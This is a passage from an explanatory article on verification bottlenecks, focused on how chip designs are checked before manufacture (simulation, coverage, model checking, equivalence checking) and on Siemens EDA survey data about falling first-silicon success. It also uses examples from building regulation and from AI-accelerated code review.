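# Verification bottlenecks: what happens when designs are produced faster than they can be checked

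## What checking a design means, and when it becomes the bottleneck

A verification bottleneck occurs when an organization produces designs faster than it can check whether they are fit to use. Suppose a chip team's software tools produce twelve circuit blocks a week, where a block is a self-contained part of a chip, such as the circuit that multiplies numbers. If the team's engineers can check only eight blocks a week, the team can confidently add only those eight to its chip, and the other four join a backlog. Faster design tools would not help, because even if they produced twenty blocks a week, the engineers would still check eight and the backlog would grow by twelve.

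Chip engineers have faced this problem for decades, because a mistake in a manufactured chip is expensive to correct. Builders, programmers and mathematicians face versions of it too. In all these fields, checking means anything people do to decide whether a design is fit to use, from reading a drawing to running a machine until it breaks.

### Specifications, verification and validation

Verification is checking that a design meets its specification, which states what the design must and must not do. NASA engineers write each requirement in a specification as a "shall" statement, and the agency's handbook defines verification as proof that the product meets each of them. An inspector can verify some requirements just by looking. One example in the handbook is a safety pin that must carry a red flag with the words "Remove Before Flight" in black letters. If the requirement is that a pilot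 can reach every control, a pilot sits in a mock-up of the cockpit and tries to reach them. Other requirements call for mathematical analysis or measured tests, and tests use the most resources.

Validation is checking that the specified product is what its users need. A product can pass verification and still fail validation. In 2014 the French state railway company, SNCF, admitted that more than 2,000 new regional trains were too wide for 1,300 of the platforms on their routes. The Independent's *Mind le gap!* put the cost of rebuilding the platforms at €50 million or more. The Connexion's *New SNCF trains 'are too wide'* reported that the company that owned the tracks had supplied dimensions for platforms less than thirty years old, but many of the stations were more than fifty years old. More verification would not have found the fault, because it would have checked the trains against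 the same faulty specification.

Chip engineers use the word "validation" differently from NASA. In *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (Chen, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026), "post-silicon validation" means testing a manufactured chip in a working system. NASA would call much of this testing verification.

Verification applies to a design, so the number of copies hardly matters. NASA runs its verification program once, however many units it builds, and then gives each unit a shorter acceptance test to catch faults of workmanship. A firm that makes a thousand different pumps has a thousand verifications to do, while a factory that makes a million copies of one pump has only one. A tool that produces more designs therefore puts more strain on checkers than a machine that produces more copies.

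### How a check goes wrong

A test also needs an oracle, which is a way to determine the right output. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of software tests that rely on large language models, gives the example of a program that decides whether a year is a leap year. If the tester enters 1900 and the program answers no, the tester needs the calendar rule to check the answer. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400, so the program is right about 1900.

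The calendar is an easy case. For most real programs, nobody knows the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort, so testers use partial oracles. They run two programs that ought to agree and investigate any difference, or they check a condition that every right answer must satisfy, such as that any year the program reports as a leap year is divisible by 4.

Suppose the program is faulty and reports 1900 as a leap year. That last check still passes the program, because 1900 is divisible by 4. Passing a faulty design is called a false acceptance, and failing a sound one is called a false rejection. For example, a tester who remembers only that century years are not leap years would reject a correct program for reporting 2000 as a leap year.

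The false acceptance rate is the share of faulty designs that a check passes. If a check passes two of forty faulty blocks, the rate is 5 percent. The number of faulty blocks among those approved also depends on how many faulty ones were checked.

*A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026) points out that testers can rarely eliminate both false acceptances and false rejections at once. False rejections use up checkers' time. When a product fails a test at NASA, for example, engineers stop to work out whether the problem is in the product or in the way they ran the test. If it was the test, they may have to run it again.

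A false acceptance does no harm if a later check catches the fault. An escape is a defect that passes every check and is found only after manufacture or release. Many car recalls begin when a driver finds a fault that got through the design reviews, the test track and the inspection at the end of the production line. Chen and colleagues note that critical bugs in chips also get past test programs with "100% coverage", where coverage measures how much of a design or its listed behaviors the tests have exercised.

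### Three meanings of "costs more"

People who say that checking costs more than producing may mean that it takes more money or labor per design, takes more elapsed time, or needs scarcer people. These often occur together, but they don't have to. For example, a firm might have sixty engineers who each design a water pump in ten weeks, and a pump might need any of three different checks.

| Work on one pump | Labor | Elapsed time | Who can do it |
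|---|---|---|---|
| Designing it | 10 person-weeks | 10 weeks | Any of 60 engineers |
| Bench tests by a crew of 20 | 20 person-weeks | 1 week | Technicians, easy to hire |
| Endurance run on an unattended rig | 1 person-week | 30 weeks | Technicians, easy to hire |
| Sign-off by a licensed inspector | 1 day | 1 day | One inspector |

The bench tests take twice as much labor as the design work but a tenth of the calendar time. The endurance run takes little labor but three times as long as the design work. With enough rigs, the run delays each pump but does not reduce the number of pumps finished in a year.

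The sign-off is cheap and quick, but it is the check that will delay the firm. Sixty engineers finish sixty pump designs every ten weeks, while the inspector signs off one per working day, or fifty in the same period.

The remedies differ as well. More money can pay for a bigger bench crew, but it can't shorten a test meant to show how a pump wears over thirty weeks, and new inspectors need years of training. The trade magazine Building reported that a House of Lords inquiry found Britain's building inspectors to be an aging workforce struggling to meet demand. Chip design has few experts of any kind. Chen and colleagues count about 78,100 hardware designers and 1,795,300 software developers, and describe research meant to let software developers design chips. If that research succeeds, the number of people who can design a circuit could grow much faster than the number who can check one.

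### When designs outrun checks

The pump inspector is a bottleneck, the stage whose capacity limits the output of the whole process. A team's checking capacity is the number of designs it can check to a given standard in a given time. Checking is the bottleneck when more designs arrive in that time than the team can check. The share of labor or money that goes to checking doesn't determine whether this happens. The inspector limits the firm's output even though signing off on a pump takes a fiftieth of the labor of designing it. Another firm might spend most of its budget on checking and have no bottleneck there because it has hired enough checkers.

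Bottlenecks also move. If the chip team raised its checking capacity from eight blocks a week to fifteen, the design tools, which produce twelve, would become the bottleneck. Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, describes the opposite shift in a Google team that works alongside AI agents. Writing software became very fast, and the bottleneck moved to reviewing and integrating the code.

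Once designs are produced faster than they can be checked, designs wait, checks become less thorough, people use unchecked designs, or somebody limits production. Most organizations probably end up with a mixture of these.

Waiting is the easiest of these to see. In England, developers need the Building Safety Regulator's approval before they build or alter a higher-risk building, usually a tall residential block. BCIS's *Latest building control approval application data* (2026) describes this approval stage, "gateway 2", as a mandatory stop/go point before construction. In the twelve weeks to November 1, 2026, the regulator received 470 applications for internal refurbishments and decided 218, according to its *Building control approval application data* (2026). It had 1,116 open cases of this kind, and the median decision took 30 weeks. For new buildings and conversions, the median approval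 took 20 weeks.

The difference between 470 and 218 overstates how fast the queue grows, because many applications leave without a decision. The Building Safety Regulator (2026) reports that from April to June it received 517 refurbishment applications and decided 237, while another 299 were invalid or withdrawn. It had 952 open cases then, so the queue did lengthen by the autumn. A lack of checkers only partly explains the delays, since the regulator says well-prepared applications move about 50 percent faster than poor ones.

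Outsiders can see a queue, but they may never notice that checks have become less thorough. The chip team could clear all twelve blocks by giving each two-thirds of the usual time and skipping the slowest tests. It would appear to have kept up, but its capacity would not have risen, because it would be checking to a lower standard. Its false acceptance rate would probably rise too. This can be reasonable if someone chooses it knowingly. NASA expects its project managers to weigh, for example, a test on a model against an analysis that costs less and reveals less, and to decide which risks to accept.

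A developer in England cannot lawfully start work on a tower before approval, so the designs have to wait. Much software needs no such approval, and programmers may be tempted to skip the check. *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (Osmani, 2026) argues that programmers who submit code without evidence that it works are leaving the checking to a reviewer, or to the users if there is no reviewer, and are not delivering faster.

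The remaining option is to produce less, or at least to accept less for checking. The programmer Armin Ronacher recommended this in February 2026 for any process in which one stage has become much faster than the rest. His example was Pi, an open-source software project that automatically closes code contributions unless they come from people it already trusts. This protects reviewers but also turns away good work by strangers. The Building Safety Regulator took a milder approach in the autumn of 2026, after monthly applications rose from 17 in July to 64 in September as developers hurried to apply before a new levy took effect. It sorted the applications into categories and warned that it would reject clearly sub-standard ones that applicants could not bring up to standard.

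Artificial intelligence makes this more pressing because it reduces the work of producing code, circuits, proofs and plans, but does not reduce the work of every kind of check equally. Mathematical proof has gained the most. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if each step is valid, so an AI system's wrong proofs can at worst waste time and computing resources, as *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) observes. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that AI agents directed by one researcher went from application code to a processor design ready for manufacture in five weeks, with no human review of the proofs. The researcher focused on the statements, the designs and the rulings. Other checks still require people or real equipment. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote security software and proved properties of it. The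 proofs eliminated whole classes of defects, but some defects were found only through test cases, trials against other systems and human review of the specifications. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026), on AI agents that devise algorithms and write proofs for them, found that repeated AI review caught many bugs without guaranteeing correctness, and called verification "the central bottleneck". For chips, Chen and colleagues expect the relative effort of verification to rise as AI produces designs more quickly. A proof is also only as useful as the statement it proves. Proving that the French trains had the specified width would not have stopped them from being too wide for 1,300 platforms.

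## How a chip is checked before it is manufactured

A chip design goes through several versions before manufacture, from a written specification to a map of the shapes that a factory will form on silicon. Engineers check each version against a reference, usually the previous version.

### From specification to finished chip

Suppose a chip's specification requires its multiplier to take two 64-bit whole numbers and output their exact product within one nanosecond. A designer writes the multiplier's logic as register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes how a circuit calculates new values from old ones and when it stores them in registers, the small memories inside a chip. Engineers have only the specification to check the RTL against, so they have to work out from its wording whether the code is right.

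Software produces most of the later versions of a design. A synthesis tool translates the RTL into a list of gates and the wires that connect them. Each gate performs a simple logical operation. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Engineers check the gates against the RTL with an equivalence checker, a program that tries to prove that two versions of a circuit always behave alike.

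Other tools arrange the gates and wires into a layout. One checking program works out which circuit the layout contains and compares it with the list of gates. Another adds up the delays along each path through the multiplier to confirm that the product arrives within the nanosecond. A third checks the shapes against the factory's design rules, which set limits such as the smallest gap between two wires. There are thousands of these rules, according to Chen and colleagues, and customers can negotiate many of them.

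After the chips are made, test machines feed inputs to each one and compare its outputs with the expected outputs, which are derived from the design. These tests catch manufacturing defects, such as a broken wire, but they don't catch mistakes in the design, because the expected outputs contain the same mistakes. Engineers look for design mistakes during post-silicon validation, when they run the chip in a working system. This stage also exposes electrical faults that depend on heat, an unsteady power supply or interference between neighboring wires. The chips run at full speed, but engineers can no longer see or control most of the signals inside them, which makes faults very hard to trace.

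### Simulating the design

*A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulation is still the main way to check RTL. A simulator calculates the signals in a circuit one clock cycle at a time. A clock cycle is one tick of the regular signal that synchronizes the parts of a chip. Engineers surround the design with a testbench, a program that supplies inputs, records the outputs and compares them with the correct outputs.

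The testbench therefore needs an oracle, a source of correct results to compare with the design's output. For a multiplier this is easy, since any computer can already multiply. Engineers at OpenTitan, an open-source project that designs security chips, can similarly check some of their encryption blocks against existing software libraries. For most new blocks, engineers have to write a reference model, a second version of the block's behavior in software. If the engineer who writes the model misreads the specification in the same way as the designer, the model and the design will agree and the test won't catch the mistake.

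Even with a perfect oracle, nobody could test every input. The multiplier takes two 64-bit numbers, so it has 2¹²⁸ possible input pairs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10²² years, roughly 800 billion times the age of the universe.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra did a similar calculation in *On the reliability of programs* for a machine at his university. Its numbers had only 27 bits, but trying every pair at about 16,000 multiplications a second would have taken 30,000 years. The machine would perform a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its working life, but Dijkstra argued that all of them had to be right, because programmers write "x times y" without knowing which values x and y will take. He concluded that testing can reveal bugs but cannot show that there are none. Ruling them out requires looking inside the mechanism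 and reasoning about its structure.

Simulators also run far fewer than a billion tests a second on a large design. *GSIM* (2025), a paper on faster simulation, puts their usual speed on large designs at a few thousand cycles a second. At 2,000 cycles a second, simulating one second of operation of a chip that runs at two billion cycles a second would take almost twelve days. For a chip like Nvidia's A100, an AI processor with 54 billion transistors, *CCSS* (2025) estimates that verification on ordinary processors can take months or years.

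Engineers can go faster by emulating the design, which means loading it onto hardware that imitates it. Many emulators use FPGAs, chips whose logic engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Systems that link tens of FPGAs can run a large design at up to a million cycles a second, according to *Parendi* (2024), so one second of chip time would take about 33 minutes. That is fast enough to start an operating system and run real programs before the chip is manufactured. But these systems are expensive, and preparing a design for them takes hours or days, so engineers can't try a small change quickly. A simulator is much cheaper and shows every signal.

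An emulator still tests only a sample of what a chip might do, and people have to write the programs it runs and decide what counts as a failure. OpenTitan's engineers, for example, test their whole chip in simulation by running C programs on its processor, and each program signals whether it passed. These tests can miss a wrong value that never affects a program's outcome.

### Choosing what to test

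Engineers can test only a sample of the possible inputs, so they have to choose it well. They write some tests by hand for cases they can think of, such as multiplying by zero. To reach cases that nobody thought of, they have a program generate inputs at random. Purely random inputs would miss important cases too. At a billion random tests a second, it would take about 300 years on average to test the multiplier with a zero.

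Engineers therefore write constraints that steer the random choices. For the multiplier, they might make the generator pick zero, one and the largest possible number much more often than it would by chance. *Hardware Verification In An Open Source Context* gives the example of a processor that receives random 32-bit instructions, with constraints limiting the generator to useful or interesting ones. OpenTitan runs each constrained-random test with 100 different seeds, the starting numbers that determine a generator's choices. Its engineers describe the number 100 as arbitrary.

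Random inputs take almost no effort to generate, but the testbench has to predict the right response to each one. OpenTitan's engineers usually write specific tests for illegal inputs because a testbench that could predict the right response to any random sequence of them would take too long to develop.

Engineers also write assertions, which are conditions that must hold whenever the circuit runs. An assertion might require every request for data to get a reply within ten cycles. If a test breaks the condition, the simulator reports the cycle in which it happened, even if the chip's outputs still look right. This makes the fault much easier to find, but the simulator can only report violations that some test triggers.

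Writing a good assertion takes skill. Zheng and colleagues describe engineers gathering requirements from text, tables, diagrams and timing descriptions, matching them to signals in the code, and specifying the exact cycle in which each event must happen. Large language models now draft some assertions, but these can be valid code and still state the wrong requirement.

### A queue with full coverage and a surviving bug

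The multiplier always gives the same answer for the same two numbers. Most blocks have memory, so their correct output also depends on what happened earlier. A queue, for example, is a circuit that holds items from one part of a chip until another part is ready for them.

Suppose a queue has four slots. In each cycle it may receive a request to write an item, a request to read one, both or neither. The specification requires it to return items in the order they arrived and to reject a read when it is empty. It must also reject a write when it is full, unless a read in the same cycle frees a slot. The designer forgets this exception and writes code that does the following:

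- If a write arrives and the queue is full, reject it. Otherwise, store the item.
- If a read arrives and the queue is empty, reject it. Otherwise, output the oldest item.

An engineer then tests the queue for ten cycles.

| Cycles | Requests | What the code does | Queue afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Write A, B, C and D | Stores each item | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | Write E | Rejects the write | A, B, C, D |
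| 6 to 9 | Read four times | Outputs A, B, C and D | Empty |
| 10 | Read | Rejects the read | Empty |

Every test result is correct, and the coverage figures look perfect. Simulators measure code coverage automatically by recording which parts of the code the tests have run, and these tests have run every line and taken every branch. Functional coverage counts how many of the situations that engineers list by hand have occurred in the tests. If the list for this queue consists of "full" and "empty", the tests have covered all of it.

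The bug is still there. Suppose the queue holds A, B, C and D, and in one cycle it receives a read and a request to write E. It should output A and keep B, C, D and E. Instead, it outputs A and rejects E, so E is lost.

Code coverage could not have revealed what the designer left out, because a tool cannot count a missing line as untested. A longer list of situations might have helped. OpenTitan's manual recommends recording whether certain events have happened together, such as a write arriving while a queue is full. But cycle 5 of the test already meets that condition, so the condition would have to include a read as well.

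An engineer could list every situation for a queue this small. It can hold zero to four items, and each cycle brings one of four combinations of requests, which makes twenty situations. The ten cycles above cover ten of them. However, a chip with ten such queues has 20¹⁰ combined situations, or about ten trillion, so engineers have to decide which ones matter.

OpenTitan's manual also describes the opposite mistake, in which an engineer lists the important situations for one AND gate and the team later adds a second gate without extending the list. The tests can then reach 100 percent functional coverage while half the design goes untested. Code coverage would reveal this gap, so OpenTitan measures both kinds of coverage.

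Coverage helps a team decide when to stop testing. OpenTitan's engineers aim for 100 percent on every measure that applies, and find the first 90 percent easy. Much of the rest may be code that no input can reach, which they exclude after review. They can also exclude features that are too hard to test and seem unlikely to cause trouble, if the designers and software engineers agree. A score of 100 percent can therefore leave out features that the team judged not worth testing.

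### Exploring every state

When a circuit has memory, the number of possible tests grows with the number of cycles as well as the number of inputs. The small queue can receive four combinations of requests in each cycle, so there are 4²⁰ possible sequences over twenty cycles. That is more than a trillion, without counting the different items the queue might store.

Many of those sequences leave the queue in the same condition, however, so a program called a model checker works with states instead of sequences. A state is the contents of all a circuit's registers at one moment. The model checker starts from the state in which the circuit switches on, finds every state that any input could lead to, and repeats this from each of those, looking for a state that breaks an assertion. If it finds one, it returns a counterexample, which Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis describe in *Model Checking* as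 an execution that shows the source of the problem. The three won the 2007 Turing Award for founding model checking.

An engineer could assert that a full queue stays full when a read and a write arrive together. The model checker would then find the fault in the four-slot queue without anyone having to think of the test, which is four cycles of writes followed by a read and a write together in the fifth.

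The engineer who writes the blog ZipCPU (2017) had reused a queue in one project after another and had tested it as a "reasonable" person might use it. In the engineer's first week with a formal verification tool, the tool also checked unreasonable uses, including a read and a write in the same cycle while the queue was full. The code wrongly treated every write to a full queue as an overflow. The tool also found registers with no starting value and a mistake in handling a read and a write while the queue was empty.

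The simplest kind of model checking checks only a fixed number of cycles ahead. A limit of four cycles would miss the bug in the four-slot queue, and a limit of 100 would miss the same bug in a queue with 1,000 slots. To cover runs of any length, a tool can use induction. It assumes that the assertions hold in some state and tries to prove that they still hold one cycle later. If the proof succeeds and the assertions hold at the start, they hold in every later cycle.

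Induction creates extra work for engineers because the tool may start from a state the circuit can never reach, such as one where a counter shows two items while the slots contain three. The tool then reports a failure that could not happen in practice, and the engineer has to write another assertion to rule that state out. The ZipCPU engineer found this the hardest part of the method.

The number of states is a bigger obstacle. A circuit with n bits of memory can have up to 2ⁿ states. If each of the queue's four slots holds a 64-bit number, the slots alone have 2²⁵⁶ possible contents. Researchers call this exponential growth the state explosion problem. *Leveraging Datapath Propagation in IC3 for Hardware Model Checking* (2023) reports that IC3, a well-known model-checking algorithm, loses efficiency rapidly as the numbers in a circuit take up more bits.

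Modern tools, including IC3, use logical formulas to describe whole sets of states instead of listing them one by one. Engineers can also simplify the design. The queue accepts and rejects requests in the same way whatever its items contain, so an engineer who wants to check only that behavior can shrink each item to one bit. The slots then have only sixteen possible combinations of contents. Such shortcuts are much harder to find for a whole processor.

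A successful proof covers only what engineers have asserted. If they assert only that a queue counts its items correctly, the proof can succeed even if the queue returns them in the wrong order. Engineers also write assumptions about a block's inputs, and the tool silently ignores any case that violates them. If a queue fails only when a read and a write arrive together, an engineer who assumed that this never happens could prove the queue correct.

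Blocks that work well alone can also fail in combination. *The Tale of the Silicon Re-Spin and the Bug That Got Away* (tomacadence, 2011), written by an engineering manager, describes a 32-bit queue that passed data between two parts of a chip with independent clocks and had worked in several generations of chips. When a new chip needed a 64-bit queue, the designer put two of the old ones side by side. Tiny differences in delay meant that a signal could sometimes reach one queue a cycle before the other. The finished chips typically ran correctly for a couple of hours, then began to send corrupted data. The bug contributed to a respin. The manager later learned that some teams shift signals by a cycle in simulation to provoke this kind of fault.

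### Comparing two versions of a circuit

Once engineers trust the multiplier's RTL, they can use it as the reference for the gates and check only whether the two ever give different outputs for the same inputs. An equivalence checker does this by joining the two versions into one larger circuit, called a miter.

The checker connects the same inputs to both versions. It then compares each pair of matching outputs with an XOR gate, which outputs 1 only if its two inputs differ. An OR gate, which outputs 1 if any of its inputs is 1, combines all the comparisons into a single signal. That signal is 1 exactly when at least one pair of outputs differs.

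Finally, the checker turns the joined circuit into a logical formula and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any inputs can make a formula true. If the solver finds inputs that make the signal 1, the versions differ on those inputs, and engineers can examine the difference. If it proves that no such inputs exist, the versions are equivalent.

*Towards Equivalence Checking of Classical Circuits Using Quantum Computing* (Quetschlich, Forster and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of two circuits, each with five inputs and two outputs. The circuits differ in one gate, which is an XOR in the first and an OR in the second. These gates behave differently only when both their inputs are 1, and the circuits disagree on four of the 32 possible input patterns, including the one where every input is 1.

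A person could try 32 input patterns by hand. For larger circuits, a solver rules out many patterns at once. When a partial choice of inputs leads to a contradiction, the solver records the reason and skips every other choice that would fail for the same reason.

Checkers also look for places inside the two versions that seem to do the same job. *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a checker first simulates random inputs and notes which internal points always match. It then tries to prove each match, working from the inputs toward the outputs. Each time it succeeds, it merges the two points into one, which makes the remaining problem smaller.

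Multipliers are hard even for this method. Chen, Zhang and colleagues report that modern SAT solvers could not prove in 12 hours that the middle output bits of two 16-bit multipliers always match. A method that accounts for every input pattern at once proved it in four minutes, but the memory it needs doubles with each extra input. Their checker chooses between the two methods for each pair of internal points. In one industrial circuit, 48 pairs needed proof. The SAT solver could not prove ten of them within an hour each, but the other method proved each of those in under three minutes. The solver proved the sixteen pairs that the other method could not, each in less than a hundredth of a second.

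Tools built for arithmetic can handle much larger circuits. *Verified Implementation of an Efficient Term-Rewriting Algorithm for Multiplier Verification on ACL2* (2022) describes a program that replaces parts of a circuit, step by step, with the arithmetic they perform. It proved a multiplier for 1,024-bit numbers correct in five minutes, although that circuit has 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible input pairs. The program reasons from the circuit's internal structure, as Dijkstra recommended. Such tools do not always automate the whole proof. In *On Automating Proofs of Multiplier Adder Trees using the RTL Books* (2025), Manjrekar, of the chip designer Arm, describes a tool that takes less than a second to check the part of a 64-bit multiplier that adds up the intermediate results. Manjrekar had not yet automated proofs about the part that produces those results.

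Equivalence checking also works for circuits with memory. If the synthesis tool keeps the same registers, the checker can pair each register with its counterpart and compare only the logic between registers, one cycle at a time. If the tool moves or removes registers, the checker may have to compare the two versions' behavior over many cycles. *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* (2026) describes a miter for this case that joins the memories of both circuits as well as their logic, which makes state explosion a problem again.

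An equivalence checker would pass the faulty queue, because its gates would lose item E just as its RTL does. The RTL is an exact reference for checking the synthesis tool's output, and the list of gates is an exact reference for checking the layout. Automatic checks can therefore cover many thousands of changes that design tools make, without an engineer reviewing each one.

A new function can be checked only against a specification that people have to write and interpret. Multiplication is unusual because its specification takes one line and everyone agrees on it. OpenTitan's engineers begin by reviewing each test plan face to face with the block's designers, the software team and the product architect. These meetings sometimes lead them to reword the specification.

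Designers can disagree about how even the small queue should behave. The ZipCPU engineer decided that if a read and a write arrive together while the queue is empty, the write should succeed and the read should fail. Another designer could reasonably send the new item straight to the reader. A solver can prove that a circuit follows either rule, but people have to decide which one the rest of the chip needs.

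## How much chip work goes into checking, and what still escapes

Much of what the chip industry knows about checking designs comes from a series of surveys that began in 2007. Siemens EDA, which sells software for designing and verifying chips, writes the questions and analyzes the answers, and Wilson Research Group carries out the survey. The latest, Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on custom chips and 284 on reconfigurable chips, or FPGAs.

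### The 2026 results

Only 5 percent of the participants who worked on custom chips reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version of a chip went into production. Siemens EDA gives the 2024 figure as 14.4 percent. Nearly all the other projects needed a respin, another manufactured version that corrects or changes the previous one. Each respin can require new masks, the templates that print a circuit's shapes on silicon. A set of masks costs tens of millions of dollars for a chip made with an advanced 3-nanometer process, according to Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*.

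Among the FPGA participants who answered the question, 98 percent said that at least one non-trivial bug had escaped into production. Siemens EDA's *FPGA Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) gave 87 percent two years earlier. A project with one such bug counts the same in these figures as a project with fifty. FPGA teams have less reason to find every bug before production, because they can load a corrected design into the same chip.

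Verification took 49 percent of project time on custom chips and 51 percent on FPGAs, and most projects were behind schedule. Harry Foster, the Siemens scientist who writes up the surveys, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that about two-thirds of projects used to run late and that the share reached 75 percent in the 2024 survey.

### Half the time or 70 percent of the effort?

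Engineers often say that verification takes 60 to 80 percent of the effort of making a chip. Zheng and colleagues repeat an estimate that it accounts for 60 to 70 percent of cost and schedule, and Chen and colleagues cite industry reports that it may take 80 percent of design effort.

In Siemens EDA's *Part 5*, a 2013 post about the previous year's survey, Foster complained that almost every article on verification opened by claiming that it took 70 percent of the effort, and that no credible source supported the figure. He did not ask engineers how much effort they spent because he expected them to repeat the number they had read so often. But by 2025, Foster wrote that 60 to 70 percent of engineering effort on chips "belongs in verification".

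The surveys instead ask about things engineers can estimate more easily, such as the share of project time spent on verification. For custom chips, the average was 49 percent in 2007 and 56 percent in both 2010 and 2012. Semiconductor Engineering's *The Weather Report* gives 53 percent for 2018. The figure reported in 2026 was again 49 percent, although chips had become much more complicated since 2007.

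Projects vary widely around that average, and some spend more than 80 percent of their time on verification. Siemens EDA's *Part 8*, on the 2022 survey, explains that projects at the low end mostly assemble already verified blocks, while those at the high end often contain many new ones.

Verification's share of the work is higher when measured by people than by time. According to Zheng and colleagues, custom-chip projects in the 2024 survey had an average of just over 14 verification engineers and about 12 design engineers at their peak, and the designers spent about half their time on verification. That is equivalent to about 20 of 26 engineers working on verification, or 77 percent.

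The peak figure probably overstates the average over a whole project, because there is little to verify at the start. Suppose a project has 12 designers for 20 months, with two verification engineers for the first ten months and 14 for the last ten. Together they work 400 person-months. The verification engineers spend 160 person-months on verification, and the designers spend half their time on it, or 120 person-months. That makes 280 person-months, or 70 percent of the total.

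The calculation also leaves out everyone who is neither a design engineer nor a verification engineer, such as anyone who arranges the layout, writes the chip's built-in software or manages the work. If there were 14 of them, the same 20 people's worth of checking would be half the work of a team of 40. Claims that checking takes "70 percent of engineering effort" and "half of project time" could both be true of that project.

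Checking probably takes well over half the labor of design and verification engineers, and a smaller but unknown share of the labor of everyone who works on a chip. The higher estimates fit some kinds of chip better than others. On processors, it is not unusual to have five verification engineers for each designer, and the same calculation gives 92 percent for that ratio. In Siemens EDA's *Part 6*, Foster concluded that he could not put a number on the effort but that it seemed to be increasing.

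Much of this labor goes into finding out why a test failed. Verification engineers spend 47 percent of their time debugging, according to SemiWiki's report on a talk by Foster about the 2022 survey. Managers find debugging hard to schedule because one bug may take an hour to trace and another a month.

### How far to trust the fall in first-silicon success

For about twenty years, roughly 30 percent of custom-chip projects achieved first-silicon success. According to Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*, the figure fell from 32 percent in 2020 to 24 percent in 2022, 14.4 percent in 2024 and 5 percent in 2026.

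Sampling error cannot explain a fall this large. If all 320 custom-chip participants answered the question, 5 percent is 16 people, and a sample of that size would put the true figure between about 3 and 8 percent, far below 30. A change in who took part is harder to rule out.

Until 2022, the organizers recruited participants from industry lists, including the members of Siemens EDA's own training site. Since 2024, they have used a company that supplies survey participants and screened people for relevant experience. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) warns against treating results from before and after the change as exactly equivalent. Some of the drop from 24 to 14.4 percent may therefore come from asking different people.

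The 2024 and 2026 surveys should be easier to compare, since that paper says both used the new approach. But Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) describes a random sample from industry lists, which conflicts with that paper's later account. Many participants in the 2024 survey also skipped certain questions.

The mix of chips surveyed also affects the first-time success rate. The 2026 survey had especially strong participation from people who work on processors, graphics chips and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. Suppose that 20 percent of simple chips and 4 percent of accelerators succeed first time. If 35 percent of participants worked on accelerators and the rest on simple chips, the overall rate would be 14.4 percent. The share working on accelerators would have to reach 94 percent for the overall rate to fall to 5 percent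 without either type of chip becoming harder to make. Under these invented rates, a changing mix could explain part of the fall, but it would have to be extreme to explain all of it.

The survey also samples people rather than chips, so a processor with 300 engineers has more chances to appear in the results than a sensor chip with ten. The 5 percent figure may therefore understate the success rate of chips in general.

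Siemens, the survey's sponsor, also has a commercial interest in the result. Flaherty quotes a Siemens vice president who called the 2024 figure "astonishing and shocking" in an article about the company's new verification tools. The company says it left its own customer list out of the 2024 survey to prevent bias. Its interest is a reason to be careful with the explanations that accompany the figures, though it does not make the figures wrong.

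Respins can have causes other than missed logic bugs. SemiWiki reports that logic or functional flaws accounted for about half of the failures in the 2022 survey. In *Analog surges as cause of IC respins*, Dempsey (2020) reports that participants in 2020 blamed analog circuit tuning in 41 percent of cases, almost twice the share in 2018. Analog circuits handle continuously varying signals, such as the voltage from a temperature sensor. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one respin can correct several flaws.

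In the 2024 survey, logic flaws were still the leading cause, but their share was stable or falling. Clarke reports in *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* that problems with safety, security, reliability and yield (the share of manufactured chips that work) were becoming more common. Participants in 2026 also blamed power, timing and firmware (the software built into a chip).

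Even a logic flaw may begin outside the design team, in the specification. Siemens EDA's *Part 12* names design errors as the main source of functional flaws in 2022, but also says that engineers and managers often complain of specifications that are wrong, incomplete or still changing. A team can verify its chip perfectly against a faulty specification and still need a respin.

Some companies budget for respins. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, a competitor of Siemens EDA, told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four. These firms use the first manufactured version partly as a very fast, expensive test.

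In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), Foster writes that the survey does not establish that any single factor, including a shortage of verification engineers, caused the decline. He suggests that the work has changed because a modern chip combines many processors with software, security features and power controls. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes how a finished product can fail when its parts interact under real conditions, even if every block has passed its checks.

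Some people in the industry say checking capacity has fallen behind, but they sell verification tools and services. Matt Graham of Cadence told Semiconductor Engineering that some companies had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without hiring to match. Ashish Darbari, who runs the verification firm Axiomise, said that on project after project he found mishandled error cases within two or three weeks of joining, because the designers had run out of time.

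The surveys are strong evidence that most complex chips now need more than one version, but much weaker evidence of how quickly the success rate fell or how much of the fall better checking could have prevented.

### How design got ahead of checking

In the late 1990s, factories could fit more transistors on a chip each year, but engineers could not design useful circuits fast enough to use them. The chip industry worried about this shortage of design capacity, which ITRS's *2001 Design* (2001), a chapter of the industry's shared technology roadmap, called the "design productivity gap".

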